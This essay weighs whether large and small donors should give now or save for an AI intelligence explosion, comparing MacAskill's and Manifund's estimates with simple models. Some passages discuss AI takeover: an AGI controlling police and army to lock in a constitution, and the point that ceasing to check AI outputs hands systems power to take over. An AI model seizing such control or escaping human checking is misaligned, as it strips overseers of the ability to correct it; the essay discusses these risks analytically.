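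*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority only if likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, an assumption it disputes. If many futures lie in between, a donor could also try to improve the ones in which people survive. In the paper's model, raising the share of resources put to their best use from 1% to 1.1% would be worth as much as raising the chance of a perfect future by 0.1 percentage points.

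### Why the transition might settle so much

These arguments give enormous weight to influencing the outcome of the transition, which makes sense only if the effects last. Past reformers and conquerors changed a great deal, but later generations undid much of it. If a donor's influence over the transition faded in the same way, her money would improve only a few decades, and saving it to spend afterwards would look better.

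In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that this time the effects could last. His concern is lock-in, where the values or institutions in charge become very hard to change. He borrows a more exact definition from the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who say lock-in happens when long-run uncertainty about some feature of the world drops sharply. The feature may keep changing. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, for instance, its government might change many times afterwards, but it could still matter permanently which country had won.

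A dominant power could lock in a constitution by training an AGI to understand it and want to uphold it, then giving the AGI control of the police and army. Copies stored in many places would protect the AGI from destruction. As the working versions learned and changed, officials could restart the original to check that those versions were still faithful to the constitution.

Other old sources of change might also disappear. Rulers die and their successors think differently, but a digital ruler need not die, and a ruler who designs the next generation can choose what it will want. Once people had invented nearly everything possible, new technology would no longer upset the existing order. A ruler also wouldn't need all these powers at the start. Someone sure of ten years in office could use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty.

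The first division of property in space could last indefinitely. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering it, whoever claims it first can keep it. MacAskill calculates that sending small, very fast probes to every reachable galaxy would use only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours, so the division could come soon after an intelligence explosion.

The value of savings would also depend on the rules for that division. If governments auctioned star systems, the richest bidders would win, and a patient fund might never have a better chance to use its money. If whoever arrived first could keep them, rockets and military power would matter more than money. If every living person received an equal share, a charitable fund would get nothing. The break-even therefore relies on a political forecast that shares of wealth will become shares of everything. Donors might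 be able to influence the outcome while the rules are still undecided.

MacAskill's own estimate is more moderate than some of his scenarios. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance (the spread of possibilities) in how valuable the future will be. That is a huge amount for one century, but it leaves two thirds unresolved, so a donor who accepts his figure shouldn't assume that money will be useless in 2100.

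*Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes an even more hopeful case for later influence, arguing that markets could keep allocating goods well in the far future and that democracies could keep correcting their errors. If this is right, no single period has to settle everything, and a later owner of the money could still buy things and argue for causes. But the same democracies could redistribute her wealth. Someone would also have to preserve them through the transition. That would itself change the transition's direction, and a donor could pay for it now.

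### Can a donor push the right way?

The direction of the transition is hard to change, even if it matters. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill lists ways to change it but describes them as only potential actions at this stage. A donor could fund AI safety research, lobby an AI company to change the values it trains into its models, or campaign for rules on who may claim resources in space. Nobody has good evidence of how much a dollar spent on any of these would change the far future.

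Kokotajlo counts only billions of dollars competing to influence AI, which leaves out much of the spending that shapes how AI develops, such as the $380 billion that the five largest American technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025. If all of that counted and influence were strictly proportional to spending, an extra $1 billion would still buy about a quarter of a percent of the influence, around 1,300 times its share of world wealth. It might change the odds of a good transition by less than that, though, because much of what happens may be beyond anyone's control.

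The donor's money might also do harm. A grant meant to make AI safer could help a reckless company catch up, and support for a strong regulator could help a future dictator. If she is 60% sure that her billion will do good, and it would otherwise do equal harm, its expected effect is a fifth of what it would be if she were certain. The break-even then rises from 2 in a million to 10 in a million. At 50% confidence, the expected good and harm cancel out, so no amount of influence is worth buying.

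Nearly everyone agrees that preventing human extinction is good, but MacAskill thinks how good depends partly on what would replace us. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at over 50%. Even if none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If those replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears, and the break-even rises to 8 in a million.

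An AI takeover would probably leave a growing AI civilisation. A donor who opposes a takeover for the sake of the far future has to judge that this civilisation would be worse than ours. Most people would agree that it would be, but this is the same kind of judgement as preferring that one country dominate rather than another. Anyone who thinks it is hopeless to make such judgements should doubt both equally.

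These objections raise the break-even by factors of four or five, which matters little against a 500-fold advantage but could overturn the case in the last row of the table. A donor who is unsure whether a grant would do good or harm can also look for grants that keep options open, such as work to delay permanent claims on space, since these require less agreement about which direction the transition should take.

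She also doesn't need to spend everything this year. Spending "now" in this comparison means spending before the outcome is settled, and Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that this period may run well into the intelligence explosion.

### Trading with people who want something else

A small share of the world's wealth could buy much of what its owner wants if other people don't want the same things. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a rich man who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's money but could end up with most of the coins, because few other people care about them as much.

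Distant galaxies might be like the coins. Most people may want a pleasant life near home and care little about matter a billion light years away. A minority wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where it is. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have everything else, and each would get almost all it wanted.

Suppose people with open-ended aims together own 1% of world wealth, and everyone else will give up the distant galaxies for very little. This group would then get nearly all of those galaxies, so each member's share of them would be about a hundred times their share of wealth. The donor, with two millionths of world wealth, would control about 200 millionths of the distant galaxies. Spending now would therefore have to raise the chance of a good outcome by about 200 in a million to be worthwhile.

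If people with open-ended aims owned half of all wealth, her share would only double. They could easily own that much, since people who become very rich turn to whatever they can't get enough of. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with open-ended aims as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, then only about one in a hundred of those bidding for the galaxies would be.

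Trade helps least when both sides want to use the same resources differently. Two people who worship different gods can't build one temple to suit both, but either could probably make a deal with an environmentalist. Some differing aims can still be combined. If one person wants future beings to be happy and another wants them to be wise, they could pool their resources to create beings who are both.

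Money saved for later could be particularly useful to donors who worry about the treatment of animals or digital minds. If most people were indifferent to digital minds and treating them well cost little, a minority could pay for it. Advanced AI might help by finding such bargains and enforcing the contracts. This has an advantage over trying to steer values now, because the donor wouldn't first have to win an argument about them.

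Someone who didn't care about animals could also exploit her concern by threatening to mistreat huge numbers of them unless she paid him. If she always paid, she might lose most of her fund, and if she refused, he might carry out the threat. On views that count suffering more heavily than happiness, even a few threats carried out could cancel much of the good that trade had done. Moorhouse and MacAskill haven't studied the problem closely and aren't sure that a legal system could prevent such threats.

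Trade also requires many owners and laws that let them use what they buy. A small ruling group might include nobody who shared the donor's values or wanted anything she had. A majority could ban uses of space that it found distasteful, however much a minority would pay. So even in a world of trade, the value of savings depends partly on the direction the transition takes.

Some bargains may be cheaper before the transition than after it. People who are not yet rich still want ordinary things, so they might give up a claim on distant galaxies in return for security or comfort. Once they have all the comfort they can use, their remaining wants may be open-ended, and their claims much harder to buy. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* considers agreements made while the outcome is still uncertain. In one kind, a party that minds risk less insures one that minds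 it more. For example, a donor with an open-ended aim could guarantee a cautious family's living standard if AI fails to bring an economic boom, in return for most of the family's gains if it does. She would need money available to make the guarantee believable, and a court or an AI that both sides trusted to enforce it decades later.

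## Should large donors spend before the transition or during it?

A donor who wants to influence the transition could spend immediately or hold her money until AI is changing the world quickly. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued for holding most of it in a podcast that Forethought released on 30 July 2026. MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might spend about 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published that August, put the figure at 30% to 50%.

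For a donor with $20 billion, MacAskill's figure would mean giving away $1 billion, or about $300 million a year. Manifund's would mean giving away $6 billion to $10 billion, or $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion a year.

MacAskill's schedule is slower than American law allows for many foundations. A foundation that must pay out 5% of its assets each year would spend about 16% of a constant fund by the end of 2029. His schedule therefore suits money that a donor still owns personally or has put in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with no minimum payout.

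### Why wait for AI workers?

According to Forethought's summary of the conversation, a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly earn returns of 10 to 100 times their investment, and markets don't seem to expect this. Over five years, a tenfold return would require growth of 58% a year, and a hundredfold return 151%.

The lower figure has a precedent in the Situational Awareness fund's stake in Anthropic, though few donors could have bought such a stake. The upper figure, a hundredfold return, is harder to believe. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in June 2026, and a hundred times that is $85 trillion, about a sixth of all the world's wealth today. An investor could earn such a return across the big AI companies only if total wealth grew enormously or if those companies took over much of what everyone else owns.

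In the formula p × R × u, a tenfold return makes saving worthwhile if p × u is above 0.1, and a hundredfold return does if p × u is above 0.01. MacAskill and Davidson also think u could be high, because money might go further during the intelligence explosion than it does now.

Their main reason, also given in L Rudolf L's essay, is that AI workers would end the shortage of capable people, so a charity could grow as fast as it could pay for computing. Donors could also choose which subjects to speed up, a strategy they call "differential intellectual development". Their examples include defences against engineered diseases, computer security, and interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside AI systems. They also mention neglected armchair subjects such as population ethics and social choice theory, the study of how groups should combine their members' preferences. AI might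 help these soonest, since they don't require a laboratory or a factory.

MacAskill and Davidson also expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains", when donors who adapt quickly can take opportunities that large institutions haven't yet noticed. For example, they expect the patent system to stop making sense. A patent rewards an inventor for expensive research with a monopoly, usually for twenty years. If AI made the research cheap, the monopoly would keep prices high for little benefit, and a donor could pay for AI to design a medicine and let anyone manufacture it. Donors might also buy ordinary people the superintelligent medical and financial advice that otherwise only a small elite could afford.

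These bargains would disappear once governments and companies caught up, so donors who wait would still have a deadline. MacAskill claims that the deadline falls some way into the intelligence explosion, and that money will still be useful after AGI arrives. Some problems can't wait that long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers which challenges people could leave to a well-behaved superintelligence, and makes exceptions for those that arise early and those where the chance to act closes early. For example, a donor worried about a coup by an AI company would have to spend before the company was strong enough to attempt one.

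### MacAskill's own doubts

MacAskill worries that the whole argument could fail if no amount of AI labour can shorten the time it takes to learn to give well. Suppose a charity pays for a new kind of schooling and wants to know whether it raises children's reading scores a year later. The charity has to wait that year however many AI analysts it has. If a foundation needs five such rounds to learn to give well, and the intelligence explosion lasts two years, one that starts when the explosion does will spend its largest sums after only one or two rounds.

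He and Davidson also discuss the risk that spending too much too quickly attracts grifters or distorts a field. This could happen before or during the explosion, but a donor who has saved nearly everything for a short period would have to spend it very quickly.

A donor's aims may also change while she waits. One remedy they discuss is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution defines the money's purpose. This would prevent her from later spending it on herself, but she also couldn't correct a mistake in the constitution.

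MacAskill returned to the idea with his colleague Mia Taylor in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). They think wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving. That seems particularly sensible for the founders of AI companies, who will be busiest just when MacAskill wants them to give most. If they kept control of their giving, they would also have to decide whether to fund work that might lower the value of their own shares, such as campaigns for stricter regulation.

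### Half of this year's giving, or 1% of a trillion dollars

Manifund accepts that AI investments may do extremely well. Its main objection is that other donors who expect an intelligence explosion already own them, so if everyone's money grows tenfold, nobody's share of the total rises.

In its example, a donor can give $1 billion this year, when it would be half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until it has grown to $10 billion. Other people plan to give $100 billion a year at that later point, but their money is all in AI shares and will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year. Her $10 billion will then be about 1% of the total. If her impact is proportional to her share of funding, giving now does about fifty times as much good.

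The result depends heavily on that simple rule, which assumes that a year's giving achieves the same total good whether donors spend $2 billion or $1 trillion, so one donor's gain in influence is always another's loss. This table keeps Manifund's amounts but changes how much good the total achieves.

| If the total good done in a year | Which choice does more good |
|---|---|
| stays the same, however much donors give | Giving now, by about 50 times |
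| rises by the same amount with each doubling of giving | Giving now, by about 70 times |
| rises with the square root of giving | Giving now, by about 2.6 times |
| rises in proportion to giving | Waiting, by 10 times |

In the square-root case, for instance, raising this year's total from $1 billion to $2 billion adds √2 − √1, or 0.41. Spending another $10 billion later, on top of $1 trillion, adds √1,010 − √1,000, or 0.16.

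The table also assumes that the opportunities stay the same. If AI workers let each later dollar do three times as much good, waiting would be slightly better in the square-root case. In the row above it, waiting would be better only if they let each later dollar do about 70 times as much good.

A reader of the post doubted that the returns were as predictable as both sides assumed, and suggested that anyone who could reliably earn them should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. Manifund replied that people who expected fast AI progress had already beaten the market with fairly obvious investments, such as Anthropic, Nvidia and the Situational Awareness fund. That fund collapsed in July, which makes it a weak example.

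### How much AI money is on its way?

The crowding argument holds only if a great deal of new money arrives soon. Manifund's figure of $100 billion a year is about twice what all the world's billionaires now give away.

The OpenAI Foundation controls one of the largest of these fortunes. It held about 26% of OpenAI Group after the October 2025 reorganisation, a stake then worth around $130 billion. At the June 2026 valuation, 26% would be worth about $220 billion, although the foundation's share has probably shrunk a little because the company has issued new shares. The foundation's first big commitment was $25 billion, roughly a ninth of $220 billion, for curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI.

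The 80% pledge by Anthropic's founders could also provide a lot of money for charity. At a $1 trillion valuation, each 1% of the company they owned would provide $8 billion, so if they together owned 10%, the pledge would provide $80 billion.

After the company went public in November, MacAskill told The Sunday Times that "a huge unlock of charitable money" would arrive in stages over the next year. In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, nescio13 (2026) quotes the interview and agrees that the money will arrive "if people are true to their word", but is less optimistic about what the company is building and compares receiving the donations to winning a hand of whist on the Titanic.

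Charities may struggle to use so much money. *What should we do about all this AI money?*, published in the magazine Asterisk, describes an essay in which Nan Ransohoff calculates that the new capital could support the equivalent of 5,000 Institutes for Progress or 100 GiveWells. The Institute for Progress is a think tank in Washington, and GiveWell recommends charities that help people in poor countries. Asterisk expects the money to arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it.

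This supports both Manifund's claim that a dollar does more good before the rush of new money and MacAskill's claim that charities are short of capable people, a shortage that AI workers might relieve. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the shortage will end before the new money has used up the best opportunities.

A pledge also leaves the timing largely open. A founder could keep her promise by giving the shares away in thirty years, and the $100 billion a year would then arrive much later than Manifund expects. If most of the new donors took MacAskill's advice, they would leave the opportunities of the next few years to anyone willing to spend early, then compete with one another during the explosion, so his advice becomes less attractive to each donor as more of the others follow it.

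### Organisations that need years to grow

Manifund's second group of objections would hold even if AI shares earned only ordinary returns. New organisations have to work out what they are for, find people who want what they offer, and earn the trust of their own staff and of outsiders. Donors also need practice, and they can learn from a grant only after seeing its results. All of this takes time, so giving now creates more places to give one to five years from now.

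MacAskill accepts much of this. He divides a donor's options into ordinary giving, investing to give more later, and spending now in ways that will let her give more effectively "at that crucial point in time". He thinks options in the last group will often look best. Manifund replies that most ordinary giving already helps donors give more effectively later, because it builds organisations and teaches donors what works. Cotton-Barratt made a similar argument in 2020.

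Their percentages may therefore exaggerate the disagreement. If a grant to a new biosecurity group both prevents some harm in 2027 and gives donors an experienced team to fund in 2029, MacAskill should be happy to make it. He and Manifund still disagree about how many such grants exist. He thinks the opportunities worth taking now are "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". Manifund thinks there are many more, and its largest example is politics. It expects spending on the 2026 American elections to reach $20 billion, and probably much more in 2028, and it considers wise leadership during an intelligence explosion extremely valuable.

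Politics can absorb the money, but that doesn't show how much the money would achieve. Opponents of California's Proposition 40 raised far more than its supporters and still won fairly narrowly. Rival donors can also respond to each other, so that both sides spend more and neither gains. Manifund also suggests, half-jokingly, buying Hampshire College or giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, which lets chosen individuals make grants. Manifund would benefit if donors spent sooner, which is a reason to look closely at its examples, though not to dismiss them.

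Manifund doubts that donors can go quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones, and names MacKenzie Scott as the classic case of someone who has. Scott has given away many billions of dollars since 2019, mostly in large grants with few conditions. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's surveys of recipients have been largely favourable, so her case may support MacAskill's view better than Manifund's. But most of her grants went to organisations that others had already spent years building.

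Physical projects are a clearer case for starting early. In a comment on the post, Denkenberger gave the examples of growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks the risk of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher around the arrival of AGI, so people need these protections well beforehand. AI might design a better factory quickly, but people will still have to build it, at least until robots can.

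### Would people still be making the decisions?

Manifund's remaining objection is to MacAskill's suggestion that a donor could eventually let "some aligned AI" run her foundation. A world where people give AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, it answers, sounds like one where they are letting AI take over. Manifund would rather spend while people still have some power, using the AI that already exists.

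The AI companies face the same difficulty. AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more and more in their safety work. Checking everything the systems produce slows progress, but if people stop checking, they give the systems the power to take over.

How much this matters depends on what the donor is buying. People can test a new vaccine or an air filter without trusting the AI that designed it, but they would find it much harder to check a proof that the next generation of AI is safe, or a new theory of population ethics. Manifund's objection is therefore strongest for alignment research. A donor who waits to hire AI workers for that research can't do so safely until the problem is largely solved. Some of the research has to be done before then, and early money could pay for it.

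Donors might also be unable to hire the best systems. In a very fast intelligence explosion, AI companies could earn more by using their chips for their own research than by renting them to a charity. The price of AI labour would then stay high for outsiders, and a donor whose AI shares had risen tenfold might be able to buy much less than ten times as much work.

### Planning for the worlds where property survives

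Savers sometimes argue that they need only plan for futures in which property survives, because if AI kills everyone or a dictator takes everything, their savings will be worthless whatever they do.

This is a good way to choose between two investments that would both be lost, but not between saving and spending, because money spent on malaria nets today does good even if property disappears in 2035. Suppose a donor thinks her fund has a 40% chance of surviving, expects it to grow 20-fold if it does, and thinks the world will still need her money in half of the futures where it survives. In those futures, a later dollar does a fifth as much good as one spent now, and in all others it does none.

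| Futures she considers | Value of saving $1 |
|---|---|
| Property survives and money is still needed | $4 |
| Property survives | $2 |
| All futures | $0.80 |

The donor should spend, although she would have saved if she had looked only at futures in which property survives. Looking only at those futures makes sense only when the alternative use of the money is just as exposed to the loss of property. If she is choosing between an index fund and endowing a school for the next hundred years, a government that seizes one may well seize the other, so the probability that property survives matters much less.

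The second condition, that money is still needed, may be harder to meet. Denkenberger quoted Zvi, who called MacAskill's position "bonkers" and argued that money given later would have far less impact. In Zvi's view, by then people will either be dead, have lost, or be winning. If they are winning, funding will be abundant and the best chances to influence the outcome will have passed. Zvi does not object to hedging or to saving for personal use, but he dislikes investing in AI because it could speed up the danger. This concern applies more to buying new shares from an AI company than to buying existing shares from another investor, because only the first gives the company money to spend.

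In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) attributed much of this disagreement to how Zvi and MacAskill view human survival. Zvi treats it as most of the victory, while MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives differ so widely that aiming for the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. On MacAskill's view, donors would still have plenty to fund after the danger had passed, and they might see more clearly what to fund once the intelligence explosion had begun. Carol N argued against saving, but she thought it made a lot more sense for someone who accepted this view.

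This answers Zvi's claim that winning would leave nothing important to fund, but donors may never get that far. A chance of extinction lowers p for every kind of later spending. Denkenberger thought MacAskill had hardly mentioned risk in the podcast.

### What formal models recommend

A simple model can show which assumptions separate 5% from 50%. Suppose donors with the same aims act together and can spend their money in two periods, now or during the intelligence explosion. The best fraction to spend now, x, satisfies

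**x / (1 − x) = R^((η − 1)/η) / (p × b)^(1/η)**

R is the return on savings, and p is the chance that they survive. b is how much good a given sum would do during the explosion compared with the same sum spent now. η is how quickly extra spending loses value within each period. If donors double their spending, the next dollar does about 70% as much good when η is 0.5, half as much when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2.

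With p at 0.5 and b at 1, the best fraction to spend now is:

| η | Tenfold return | Hundredfold return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 93% |

High returns are a strong reason to wait if opportunities run out slowly. In the top row, moving from one end of MacAskill's range of returns to the other changes the result from roughly Manifund's lower figure to below MacAskill's own. If opportunities run out quickly, high returns are instead a reason to spend more now, because donors will have more than enough later anyway.

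If η is 1, the return doesn't affect what share to spend now. Spending only 5% now would be justified if p × b were 19. With an even chance of keeping the money, a given sum would have to do 38 times as much good during the explosion as it does today. At the same odds, spending Manifund's 30% to 50% now would require the sum to do between two and five times as much good.

Nobody has measured η well for giving that aims to influence AI. If AI workers remove the hiring bottleneck, η could be lower during the explosion than it is now, which would favour waiting more than the table suggests. The model leaves out donors with other aims, who might fund the best opportunities first.

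Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a much more detailed model in 2022 for funders who want AGI to go well. In it, money buys research and influence, both of which go out of date, and what the funders have built up by the time AGI arrives affects the chance of success. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending no more than 3% a year.

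If a fund neither grew nor received new money, spending at those rates from August 2026 would use up between 16% and 77% of it by the end of 2029. Manifund's recommendation falls inside that range and MacAskill's falls well below it. The model's inputs include the date of AGI, how hard it is to make AGI go well, the return on investments and how quickly extra spending loses its value. An early AGI date leads to earlier spending because the model assigns no value to money left when AGI arrives. MacAskill rejects that assumption, so the model can't settle his dispute with Manifund, but it does show that the best spending rate depends heavily on whether money can still do good after AGI arrives.

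### Donors with ordinary incomes

MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. This is probably because only large donors can use up the best opportunities. If there are $300 million of excellent grants to make this year, someone with $20 billion soon has to turn to worse ones, while someone with $5,000 can fund part of an excellent one.

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist in their thirties, argued that both good and bad outcomes from superintelligence favour small donors giving generously to global health straight away. If it goes horribly, nobody will be around to help in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need much help.

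Caleb Maresca, the economist who built the two models of interest rates, replied that the outcome might lie in between. AI could leave billions of people without work or savings while making capital more valuable, so a donor who had saved would have more money and many people to help. AI could also go well for humans but not for animals. Cook disagreed about saving because he thought people would most likely lose control or die out, and that a good outcome would probably be too strange for private capital to matter much.

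Another commenter, Jackson Wagner, thought Maresca's scenario was possible but rather specific. He expected a period in which AI roughly as capable as people was transforming the economy and ordinary people could still influence the outcome. Donors would have more money then and a clearer idea of what to do with it, but so would everyone else. Today fewer people work on these problems, though it is harder to tell which efforts will help. Wagner wrote this in early 2025, and MacAskill and Manifund later argued over many of the same points.

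On these numbers, a donor like the biologist does better to give now. Suppose she has $25,000, enough to save between four and five lives at Bouchard's price of $5,500 each. If she invested it with an even chance of keeping the money and earned a tenfold return, waiting would save more lives on average only if saving a life still cost less than $27,500. She would also have to earn that return without access to private AI companies, and then find people whom donors with new AI fortunes hadn't already helped.

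She might still want to influence the transition, and Wagner suggested looking for gifts that would also help people now. One of his examples was lobbying to reform clinical trials and get new treatments to poor countries quickly. If AI speeds up medical research, these changes would let patients benefit sooner, and governments might get used to sharing what AI produces.
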